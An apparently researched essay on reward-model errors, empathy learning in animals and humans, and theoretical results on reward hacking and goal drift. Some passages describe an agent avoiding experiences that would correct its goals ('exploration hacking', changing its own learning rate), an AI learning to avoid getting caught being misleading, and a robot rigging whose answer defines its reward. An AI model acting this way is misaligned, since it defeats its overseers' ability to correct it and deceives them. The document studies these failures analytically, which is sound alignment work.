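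Byrnes had already raised the objection under Millidge's post, with chocolate as the example. Millidge accepted much of it, replying that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience and become desensitised to strong experiences they watch often. Where empathy persists, Millidge's main explanation is that the brain does something else with the error signal. Another circuit might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue real reward or punishment, producing shared happiness with a friend and schadenfreude towards an enemy. A friend's pleasure would then bring real reward, so the prediction would be correct and further experience would reinforce it.

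Byrnes suspects that the brain can detect when a thought is an empathetic simulation and withhold the error signal. Both he and Millidge therefore think that plain reward learning would tend to remove the spillover, and that something extra preserves it where it lasts. But Millidge thinks evolution and learning build social emotions from the spillover, while Byrnes thinks the extra mechanism explains nearly all of these emotions and wants to know exactly what it is.

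Some reactions may survive without a mechanism specific to empathy. Byrnes says he still cringes a bit when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He suggests that the brain learns only weakly from false alarms because they do little harm. If a flash in the corner of the eye is followed by a blow to the stomach 2% of the time, it is worth tensing the stomach every time.

To see what this does to the correction rule, suppose the learning rate is 0.5 after a real blow and 0.005 after a false alarm (these rates are invented). The predicted chance $p$ of a blow settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

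$$0.02 \times 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.98 \times 0.005\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.67$, more than thirty times the true frequency. Someone else's punch never lands on the observer, so that prediction does eventually decay to zero, but it takes about 138 sightings to halve. Few people see that many real punches. Byrnes doesn't expect the same sloppiness in judgements of whether a thought is good or bad, to which he guesses the brain devotes some 10,000 times as many neurons.

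### Rats that watch other rats

Much of Millidge's evidence comes from animals. Millidge thinks a circuit that predicts bodily reflexes causes freezing or flinching at another's pain, while the reward model itself produces the motivation to help. Millidge expects the circuit and the reward model to misgeneralise in the same way.

The spillover seems to be real. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, rats watched another rat receive electric shocks through the floor. Those that had been shocked before froze more than any other group, including rats that watched the same thing without that experience. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice* reports that mice froze at another's shocks only if they had gone through something similar 24 hours before. A model trained on the animal's own pain should produce this pattern. But it can't fully explain the freezing, because an earlier study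 found that mice with no experience of shocks froze too, perhaps because the shocks they witnessed were more severe. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* describes another effect that Millidge mentions, in which bystanders become more sensitive to pain when a companion is suffering.

The reaction to another's pain mostly faded with repetition in the experiments that checked. In *Repeated Witnessing of Conspecifics in Pain* (2015), rats that had experienced shocks watched a familiar rat receive them in six sessions. The observers froze in the first session and gradually less in later ones. *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* (Church, 1959) measured how much rats slowed their bar pressing while another rat was in pain, and found that any slowing disappeared rapidly.

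Church then gave some of the rats six one-second shocks, each after 30 seconds of shock to the other rat, so that the other's pain now predicted their own. Their pressing dropped sharply whenever the other rat showed pain, and the effect weakened over time but was still there after ten days. Rats that received shocks at unrelated times showed a smaller drop. Both halves of the experiment fit the correction rule, since the reaction faded when the other's pain had no consequences for the observer and became strong when it did.

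*Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022) reviews the experiment closest to Byrnes's cookie example. A rat watched through a mesh as its neighbour received sugar pellets. At first the watcher made more of the high-pitched calls that go with pleasant events, but after several pellets it made more of the lower calls that go with unpleasant ones. Its release of dopamine, a chemical that signals whether events are better or worse than expected, also rose at first and then fell.

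This supports Byrnes on the direction of the change. But his simple model predicts that the watcher ends up indifferent, whereas these rats came to dislike the neighbour's good fortune. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the rats had understood that they would not get the food. According to the review, the pleasant calls also came at the beginning of blocks of trials, so the initial reaction may return after a break instead of vanishing.

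Experiments in which rats choose whether to cause harm give Millidge better support. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, found that rats avoid a lever that shocks another rat, even an unfamiliar one, and that rats that had experienced pain before avoid it more. But according to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, this aversion declined when the harmful lever delivered three pellets and the harmless one delivered only one.

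Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, also found that rats gave up food to spare a neighbour. In another test, a tone signalled a coming shock, and a light then showed which of the two rats would get it. Dopamine in the recorded rat rose when the neighbour received the shock, which looks more like relief than sympathy.

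These choices show that another's pain affects what rats do, but not that the effect comes from an uncorrected error. A companion's distress may be unpleasant in itself, through an innate reward signal, and it may also carry information. In *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023) conclude that rodents can share others' positive states and prefer actions that promote them, and argue that these tendencies may have selfish benefits. If a calm companion usually means that the place is safe, an agent that feels better near one is predicting its own reward correctly.

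Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Each group first showed a spike of empathy towards both sides, then suppressed its response to the other side. Years of experience had evidently not removed the initial reaction. That reaction could be an uncorrected error or an innate response, and the study can't show which.

### When another's happiness pays

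A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that empathy could last without special circuits because, in a very social species, and especially for the young, other people's well-being often predicts one's own, so the learned value would be right most of the time. Byrnes didn't accept this as an explanation of adult kindness. He compared it to driving, which he wasn't allowed to do as a child but started without hesitation once he was old enough. If caring about others were learned in the same way, people would stop when it no longer benefited them.

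*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, a 2025 paper in *Psychological Science*, tests the first half of this proposal in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Wachtel describes the procedure in *How the Brain Learns to Care*. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed a gain or loss for the participant. Some participants tended to gain when the character was happy, and others when the character was unhappy.

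People in the first group later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even when the scenes brought no rewards. They also worked harder for rewards that came with the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character and sometimes lost points by choosing one the character would like. They were still more likely to choose what the character preferred, or they hesitated longer before going against it.

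The experiments support a central part of Millidge's theory: people can attach reward to another's mental state as an abstract concept, and the attachment carries over to new situations and affects choices. However, the experiments don't test the disputed step, because the character's happiness did predict the participants' gains when they learned the association, whereas Joe's cookie never brought the observer any reward.

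The association's persistence after the payments stopped is harder to interpret. It could count against Byrnes, who expects people to adapt to the new situation. But in the scenes without rewards, participants may have had no reason to conclude that the old connection had ended. A better test would continue the original task for many trials over several days, with the payments visibly set to zero, and measure how fast the empathy declined.

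The evidence favours Byrnes on the narrow point that matters for reward models. Errors from overlapping codes occur, and they shrink when the agent can distinguish the situations and keeps getting readings that contradict the errors. The animal experiments are only rough evidence for this, since the animals could also have frozen less because they stopped paying attention. Byrnes thinks people similarly learn to look away from suffering, which would leave the prediction itself unchanged.

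### Correction against drift

So far the representation has stayed still. If it drifts, new error arrives while readings remove the old, and the outcome depends on which is faster. A simple model illustrates the balance. Let $e$ be the reward model's error in one situation. At each step, drift adds $d$ to the error, and with probability $q$ the agent gets a reward reading that removes a share $\alpha$ of it. On average,

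$$\mathbb{E}[e_{t+1}] = (1 - \alpha q)\,\mathbb{E}[e_t] + d.$$

The average stops changing when the expected correction, $\alpha q\,\mathbb{E}[e]$, equals $d$, so the error settles at

$$\bar e = \frac{d}{\alpha q}.$$

The table below shows the results for $d = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. In the last column, the drift is the same size at each step but is equally likely to go up or down, instead of being steady.

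| Chance of a reading ($q$) | Average error, steady drift | Typical error, random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.023 |

If the largest reward is 1, an error of 0.01 hardly matters, but an error of 1 is as large as that reward. The agent in the bottom row learns by the same rule as the one in the top row and drifts no faster, but it gets a reading only once every hundred steps. Its error also takes longer to build up, on the order of a thousand steps instead of ten, so a short test could miss it.

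The middle column is based on the pessimistic assumption that drift always pushes the prediction the same way. If the direction is random, most of the drift cancels out, and cutting the number of readings a hundredfold raises the typical error only tenfold. Real drift is probably somewhere between these two cases. The random motion of codes during training is close to the case in the last column, but long training on one new kind of data could push a network's old predictions steadily in one direction.

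The model makes other simplifying assumptions. It has a single situation, so it leaves out how an update for one situation changes the predictions for others. It treats drift as a small change in a prediction, which suits a gradual recoding better than a concept that splits. The learning rate is constant, and the readings have no noise, so a higher learning rate is always better. Real readings are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction fluctuates by about 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and by about 0.58 at a rate of 0.5.

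The least realistic assumption is that readings arrive at random. An agent's choices determine which situations it experiences, so $q$ depends on its predictions. This usually helps correct overestimates, because the agent seeks out the situations it overrates. But if the agent avoids a situation, $q$ is zero there and the error is never corrected.

### Errors that experience leaves alone

Bad luck can lead an agent to avoid something good. Suppose an unfamiliar berry gives a reward of 2 half the time and −1 the other half, so it is worth 0.5 on average. The agent starts with a predicted reward of 0.05 and can always do nothing for a reward of 0. If the first berry is bad, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the prediction to −0.055, and an agent that always picks the option with the higher prediction never tries another. Half of such agents stop after the first berry. The rest continue, but their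 predictions keep fluctuating, and eventually a run of bad berries stops them too. Once an agent stops, it gets no more experience of the berries, so its prediction stays too low. Occasional random trials would correct the error, but the agent would then sometimes try things that really are bad.

An agent can't always repeat a mistake until it learns to avoid it. In the earlier paint example, the robot predicted 2.5 for a painted stone and 1 for real fruit. If each reading of 0 removes a tenth of the prediction, the robot paints nine stones before it goes back to fruit, which takes an afternoon. An agent that overestimates the reward for deleting a database gets its first reading only after the data are gone. The correction rule guarantees improvement only in the long run and doesn't limit the damage the agent does before then.

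The rule can also fail because it changes weights only when there is an error, so the first feature that predicts reward well enough can keep all the credit. Suppose the fruit robot has come to value only redness, with weights (0, 1). Every ripe red fruit it picks now brings the reward it predicted, so the error is zero and the weight on ripeness stays at zero however many it picks. Psychologists call this effect "blocking". In the 1960s, Leon Kamin found that rats which had already learned that one signal predicted a shock learned little about a second signal presented together with the first.

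The order of learning may matter for more serious goals. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". He doubts that the first is simpler, since both require a model of what the other person believes, and he is fairly sure that an AI would learn the second one first, because it connects directly to the other person's visible annoyance. Once it has, ordinary feedback gives it little reason to change. (This is partly specification gaming as well, since the penalty really does depend on getting caught.)

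A different failure occurs when the prediction helps to produce the signal that should correct it. Scott Alexander's essay *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality* (2021) discusses beliefs that resist contrary evidence because they change how that evidence is experienced. Byrnes connects this to fear of spiders. In his account, a learned predictor can trigger the bodily reaction it forecasts, such as arousal. If just thinking of a spider causes strong arousal, the arousal seems to confirm the prediction, and the brain gets no signal that a garden spider was harmless.

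The correction rule shows how strong this effect can be. Let the learning signal be a mixture, with a share $\lambda$ coming from the true reward and the rest from the prediction itself:

$$r' = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\hat r, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha\,(r' - \hat r) = \alpha\lambda\,(r - \hat r).$$

The effective learning rate is $\alpha\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the signal that comes from outside. If that share is only 5%, an initial error of 0.5 falls to 0.45 after 20 harmless encounters, compared with 0.06 if the whole signal comes from outside. If none of it does, the error never falls. Byrnes notes that thousands of repetitions may not be enough to correct the error and that change may require carefully designed exposure therapy. Blocking correction can also be useful, and he thinks human compassion relies partly on suspending updates when no other people are present.

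### Agents that choose what to learn

An agent that understands how it learns may avoid a correction by staying away from experiences that it foresees would change what it wants. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calls something similar "exploration hacking". Byrnes points out that this behaviour can be good or bad for the designers, since an AI might use it to protect good desires or to prevent anyone from correcting bad ones. An AI could also use more direct methods, such as changing its own learning rate.

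Whether an agent would want a reading of a stone's true worth depends on how it treats its reward model. Suppose it will make 100 choices between a stone and a fruit that it knows is worth 0.4, and the reward model predicts 0.5 for stones. One kind of agent treats 0.5 as an estimate, say an even chance that all stones are worth 1 or all are worth 0. Without a reading, it expects a total of 50 from always choosing stones. With a reading from the first stone, it expects 100 if stones are worth 1, and 39.6 from switching to fruit if they are worth 0. The average is 69.8, so it should want the reading.

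Another kind of agent simply wants stones, with a strength of 0.5. It foresees that a reading of 0 would turn it into an agent that collects fruit for the remaining 99 choices. By its present standards, it would lose 0.1 on each choice, or 9.9 in total, so it has a reason to avoid the reading.

Byrnes expects the second attitude by default in agents that care about the distant future. Someone on a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often accept that their desires change as they get older, and many are glad of it. A commenter doubts that this is reassuring about far more intelligent agents, because ordinary people may not be optimising hard enough to think of protecting their goals. Both points concern capable planners with some understanding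 of themselves. The fruit robot has no model of its own learning, so it could avoid a reading only by accident.

Having an agent treat its reward function as unknown doesn't remove the problem if the agent can influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues analyse an agent that has one life in which it both learns its reward function and tries to maximise it. A learning process assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each candidate reward function $R$, given the agent's history $h$, which depends partly on the agent's actions.

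Suppose the fruit robot has to ask one of its two owners what to collect. In an hour it can gather five stones or one fruit. It already knows that Mara will say stones and Ben will say fruit. If the owner's answer determines what counts as reward, the robot will ask Mara, because it can then expect a reward of 5 instead of 1. It learns nothing about the world by asking, since it knew both answers beforehand, but it steers its official goal towards the easier task.

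The robot may even give up reward to do so. Suppose that visiting Mara lowers its score by 1, whether stones or fruit count. If it visits her and collects stones, it scores 4 if stones count and −1 if fruit does. If it asked Ben without losing any points and then collected stones anyway, it would score 5 or 0, which is better in both cases. But after talking to Ben it would judge itself by fruit, so it prefers to visit Mara and lose the point. Armstrong and colleagues show that agents of this type can make choices that are worse according to every relevant reward function, and can also refuse to learn.

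The paper defines two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the expected result of its learning by choosing a different policy. In simplified form, the average of $P(R \mid h)$ over possible histories must be the same for every policy. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter:

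$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence to shift its beliefs about a fact in a particular direction. Averaged over what it might see, $P(\mu \mid h)$ equals the prior probability of $\mu$. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If the robot knows that its owners disagree but has no idea who wants what, asking either of them gives the same odds, yet its choice of whom to ask still decides the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process is uninfluenceable when the set of possible environments is rich enough.

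An agent that reads the output of a fixed reward function is in a fairly good position by this standard, because it can choose which readings to get but can't change what the function would output in a given situation. The agent can bias what it learns when the readings are people's opinions and the learner treats each one as a fact about reward, regardless of how the agent obtained it. For example, if a robot asks only its most lenient owner for ratings, its predictions will be confirmed every time. To prevent this, the designers have to specify how the true reward depends on facts outside the robot's control, such as by fixing in advance whose answer counts. That requires them to already know much of what they wanted the agent to learn.

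## Are exploitable errors unavoidable?

The pessimistic claim is that, whatever rule an agent learns by, its reward model will contain an error that its own search will exploit if the agent rarely observes its reward and its representation keeps changing. For this to matter, the error has to exist, the search has to reach it, and acting on it has to greatly reduce the true reward the agent gets.

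The fruit robot example shows why no learning rule can exclude the error. The robot's rewards so far fit both a world in which the reward function rewards ripeness and one in which it rewards redness, so any learning rule predicts the same reward $x$ for a red stone in both. The true reward is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so the errors are $|x|$ and $|1-x|$. These add up to at least 1, so the prediction is off by at least 0.5 in at least one of the two worlds.

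This proves only that every rule makes errors in at least one world. A robot built to assume that ripeness matters, for example, predicts perfectly in every world where that assumption is true.

The search may also never reach the error. If the robot has to choose between a red stone and a ripe green fruit, every rule can lose, because one is worth 1 and the other 0, and which is which depends on the world. But if a ripe red fruit is also available, a rule that always chooses it loses nothing, because it is worth 1 in both worlds. This is true even though the rule predicts the stone's value no better than before. So the claim about search must also assume that the agent has no option it knows to be good, or doesn't take it.

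### How demanding it is to have no reversals

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved the best-known impossibility result. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the total rewards that a policy can expect under each function. For a learned reward model, this means that some change of policy looks like an improvement and is really a loss. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes a small region with room to move in every direction, such as the set of all policies that may choose at random. On such a set, a reward model that isn't indifferent between all policies is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward function does.

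The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of each one's reward times how often the policy visits it. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some step in that space increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other. Wherever there is room to take that step, the policies at its two ends are a reversed pair.

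The fruit robot with weights (0.5, 0.5) illustrates both the theorem and its limits. It predicts a reward of 1 for a ripe red fruit and 0.5 for both a ripe green fruit and a red stone, while the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. There is no reversal if the robot must pick one of the three outright, because it rates the green fruit and the stone as equal but never ranks a worse option above a better one. A reversal appears once it can choose at random. A coin flip between the red fruit and the stone has a predicted reward of 0.75 and a true reward of 0.5, whereas always picking the green fruit has a predicted reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1. However, a robot that maximises its predicted reward always picks the red fruit, which has the highest possible true reward.

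Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A behaviour with a low predicted reward and a high true reward counts towards a reversal, though an agent is unlikely to come across it. Their example is an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

The theorem still applies when we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But the reversals among good policies can be tiny. If the fruit robot picks red fruit 98% of the time and stones otherwise, its predicted reward is 0.99 and its true reward is 0.98. If it picks red fruit 97% of the time and green fruit otherwise, its predicted reward is lower, at 0.985, but its true reward is higher, at 1. Choosing the first policy over the second loses 0.02 of true reward.

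The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For such a set, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable counterpart that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. Their proof gradually changes the true reward function until two policies it ranked differently tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a reward function that isn't indifferent between them can only agree with the true order or reverse it. The exception helps a learning agent less than it might seem, because the construction starts from the true reward function, which the agent doesn't have.

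The same paper proves the corresponding impossibility for world models, and it also shows how to measure the size of a reversal instead of only its existence. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the world model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance). With $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective planning horizon, the paper's bound can be rearranged to show that the true and predicted values cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than

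$$\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta + H - 1}$$

each. For $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 0.09 at a horizon of 10 steps and about 9 at a horizon of 100. Errors in the reward model add up more slowly. If every prediction is within $e$ of the true reward, the agent misjudges the value of any policy by at most $eH$, so it loses at most $2eH$ by choosing the wrong one. With $e = 0.001$, that is 0.02 at 10 steps and 0.2 at 100. An error can therefore be unavoidable and still be too small to matter.

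Other researchers have weakened the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reward model whose predictions correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls it hackable only if optimising it fully gives less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy picks at random among the red fruit, the green fruit and the stone, for an average reward of 2/3. The robot that maximises its predicted reward gets 1, so its reward model is not hackable. Once the robot can paint stones, it gets 0, and the same model is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable under this definition, so exploitation in this sense is avoidable, though the repair depends on feedback.

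### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the size of the loss. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system moves resources towards its objective, utility first rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, with revenue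 and engagement at 7.07 and the others at 0.

The loss is modest here because the neglected attributes stop at 0. The main theorem gives the condition for an unlimited loss. For every level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If some omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any fixed objective that leaves it out eventually brings utility below $u$. Even at the state in this set that scores best on the robot's objective, the robot can lower the omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. The resulting state scores higher than any state in the set, so its utility must be below $u$.

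For example, let utility be $2 - e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, with $x + y$ at most 0, and let the robot maximise $x$ alone. At $x = y = 0$, utility is 0. At $x = 3$ and $y = -3$ it is about −18, because the gains from more $x$ shrink while the losses from less $y$ grow. If utility were simply $x + y$, the same trade would leave it unchanged. Leaving out a feature can therefore cause very large losses when the agent keeps making trades that lose more utility than they gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that trades that start out worthwhile may end up this way because further increases in an attribute can add less and less utility or use up more and more resources.

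Two papers from 2026 argue more broadly that reward hacking is inevitable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* builds on a 1991 proof by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that people with several tasks shift their effort towards whatever is easy to measure. The paper treats an AI system under a reward model as the same problem and concludes that hacking is structurally inevitable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes hacking as inevitable when an objective passes through an information bottleneck, but presents this as a hypothesis, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis.

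Both arguments hold only if the omitted dimensions affect the true reward. If reward depends on just one of a representation's 512 features, the reward model may need only that feature. Much of the argument also concerns the gap between an evaluation and what its designers want, so it applies more directly to specification gaming than to errors in predicting a fixed reward function.

More data doesn't always limit the loss either. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent ends up with the worst possible average reward even after learning from unlimited comparisons. Their theorem holds for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 if the goal's reward $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. For $\varepsilon = 1/100$, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough.

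### When accurate predictions do protect the agent

A reward model can have a very low average error and still lead to a large loss, because training and planning weight situations differently. Suppose painted stones appear in one in 10,000 situations in the robot's training data. Its reward model predicts 2.5 for them instead of 0 and makes no other errors, so its average error is 0.00025. The robot then paints stones all day and gets 1 less reward each time than it would from picking fruit.

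A simple inequality gives the condition for safety. Let $D$ be the average size of the error in the training data, and suppose that neither the policy the agent chooses nor the best policy visits any situation more than $C$ times as often as the data do. Each policy's predicted reward per choice is then within $CD$ of its true reward. The chosen policy has the higher prediction, so its true reward can fall short of the best by at most

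$$2CD.$$

For the painted stones, $C$ is 10,000 and the inequality only limits the loss to 5. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.000005. If the data contained no painted stones, $C$ would be infinite and no average error, however low, would be enough. If the data cover every situation, a low enough average error guarantees a low loss, but how low the error must be depends on the situation that the data cover worst.

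Limiting the search also limits $C$. Best-of-$n$ sampling can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. Even so, *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower bound on the loss from best-of-$n$ sampling that grows roughly as the reward model's typical error times $\sqrt{n}$. With a typical error of 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the loss can be about 1. The paper's own method favours high scores without always taking the highest, so the chosen answer's score overstates its true reward by an amount that stays finite however large $n$ becomes.

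All of this takes the reward model's average error as given. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, also analyse how a network finds the features that it needs to make this error small. In their setting, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction $\theta^*$ through an unknown curve:

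$$r^*(x) = \sigma^*(\theta^* \cdot x).$$

A two-layer network learns in two stages. It first adjusts its features on examples weighted towards high rewards, and a constant fraction of its neurons provably learn the hidden direction. The weighting has to stay mild at this stage, or a few misleading high-reward examples can dominate before the feature has formed. The network then freezes its features and fits only the output weights, using fresh reward readings.

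The resulting policy chooses $x$ with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$. The temperature $\beta$ controls how hard the policy optimises, with lower values favouring high predictions more strongly. The loss due to errors in learning is at most

$$\frac{2 M \mathcal{D}}{\beta} \, \min_c \lVert \hat r - r^* - c \rVert.$$

Here $M$ is the largest magnitude of the true reward in the region considered, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how well the weighted training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. The last factor is the typical prediction error on those data. A constant offset $c$ doesn't count toward this error, because adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the policy.

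So the loss is bounded if the network has learned what reward depends on and the data cover where the policy goes. Tightening the bound can take a lot of data. The part due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of readings, so halving it takes 16 times as many. If the true reward curve has an ordinary rounded peak, halving the temperature multiplies this part by about 2.6 even if coverage stays the same, and offsetting that takes about 45 times as many readings. These figures are for an idealised version that weights examples by their observed rewards. A more practical version weights them by an earlier reward model's predictions. Its bound is looser because an imperfect model can concentrate the weights on a narrow region where its predictions are too high.

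*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives another guarantee of this kind for language models. It also shows that combining several reward models reduces hacking if their errors are unbiased, but not if they share flaws. Training for the worst case can also give a guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy avoids goal misgeneralisation if its largest shortfall in any level is close to the smallest achievable, though this again assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels that matter.

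### What a changing representation adds

None of the negative results requires the representation to change. Skalse and colleagues compare two fixed reward functions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a fixed objective, and the painted stones fool a robot whose features never change. Freezing the representation therefore would not rule out exploitable errors.

Updating the objective can even remove an error by adding a missing feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updates can turn a process that loses utility into one that gains it. Utility rises in every round if the objective always contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use, the robot wastes nothing, and the updates come quickly compared with how fast the robot changes the world. The proof requires the condition about waste, without which the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to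 switch the robot off at once.

The loss comes from new ambiguities that arise after the rewards have been collected. Suppose "ripe" splits into "ripe" and "looks ripe", and the old rewards fit both. The robot has to choose between a dull ripe fruit and a glossy unripe one before it gets another reward reading. If the reward function is equally likely to track either concept, the robot loses 0.5 on average under any learning rule. After $K$ such splits, the expected loss is at least $K/2$, and it is larger if the robot repeats a mistake many times before a reading corrects it.

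Whether the total keeps growing depends on whether $K$ does. If the representation settles and readings continue, the robot eventually stops making mistakes, and its average loss per choice falls towards zero. If new concepts keep arriving forever at a steady rate, the average loss doesn't fall to zero. Exploitable errors can therefore occur even with a fixed representation, but a changing one can keep producing new errors.

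The existing guarantees for agents with changing features do not cover that second case. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) proves that the total excess error of its world model grows only logarithmically with time, but it assumes that the features stabilise as data accumulate. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) bounds the loss of an agent that relearns its features every round. Its proof assumes that each new set of features can closely approximate the values the agent needs to compute.

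*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) analyzes a value network whose features change as it trains, in an environment with a special structure. The agent explores for a while and then commits to a policy. Its total loss over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so its average loss per episode shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, or about tenfold when the number of episodes increases a thousandfold. A guarantee on loss is therefore possible even when features change, but an agent that explores and then commits is quite different from one that keeps forming concepts for years with few rewards.

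Changes in a policy can also make old reward data inadequate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original policy's answers doesn't in general converge to the right parameters for the optimised policy's answers. Retraining can correct this by weighting each answer according to how much more or less often the new policy gives it. But this only reweights answers the old policy sometimes gave, so it provides no reward data on new kinds of answer.

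### Where Millidge and Byrnes part

Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that an AI's ability to judge outcomes will generalise to new situations better than its ability to bring them about. Reward models are often small additions to a much larger network, yet they work well, which suggests that judging is the easier task. Similarly, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. People also discuss their values constantly, so a world model trained on what they write learns about those values with little extra training.

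Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Reward models on top of large networks have worked under limited optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand optimisation better, so their small size is partly a weakness. The comparison with proofs assumes a reliable checker, but the reward model's reliability is the point in dispute. The argument from unsupervised learning is a good one. If a representation already contains the right concept and makes it easy to learn, the chance of choosing that concept at each split is much better than even. If the chance is 99%, the expected loss per split is 0.01 instead of 0.5.

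Millidge also concedes that a reward model may still have adversarial weaknesses, which a policy could find if it optimises directly against the model without regularisation and has much greater representational power than the reward model does. Millidge says that this gap in power is typical of current systems.

Byrnes replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025). He expects future AIs to generate new ideas, select the good ones and build on them, as human science does. This process can keep improving an agent's abilities in unfamiliar situations because experiments show whether a theory is true and whether a plan works, but there is no comparable ground truth for whether an outcome is good. New knowledge also creates new options, so the agent keeps moving further from the conditions in which it acquired its motivations.

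He illustrates this with Ev, a fictional designer who built human beings 100,000 years ago and gave them innate drives that worked well in Africa at the time. Ev returns today and finds ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives are the same, but people have invented options that she never considered.

Much of this story describes specification gaming, as this report uses the term. Ice cream really is sweet, so a person who predicts pleasure from it has made no error. Byrnes's argument applies to reward models mainly when readings are too rare to test the agent's predictions between changes of concept.

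Byrnes grants the optimists that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful could apply it in a wide range of situations. In the discussion of *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he questions whether the motivation would survive as the AI repeatedly changes its ontology, its ideas and its available options, which he considered untested at the time. A commenter objects that goals based on learned concepts should generalise further than goals based on simple sensory signals, as human drives are at first. Byrnes accepts that designers could try to set an AI's goals through its concepts, but that doesn't settle what happens to those goals when the concepts change.

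So Millidge and Byrnes disagree about whether the agent's search will stay among situations where its learned concepts give clear answers. Millidge treats a new situation as another input to a representation that already contains human values. Byrnes expects the agent to create situations and concepts for which neither its past rewards nor human writing determines the answer. Their disagreement closely matches the conditions in the theorems, since Millidge's view requires good coverage and fairly stable features, and Byrnes expects powerful agents to lose both.

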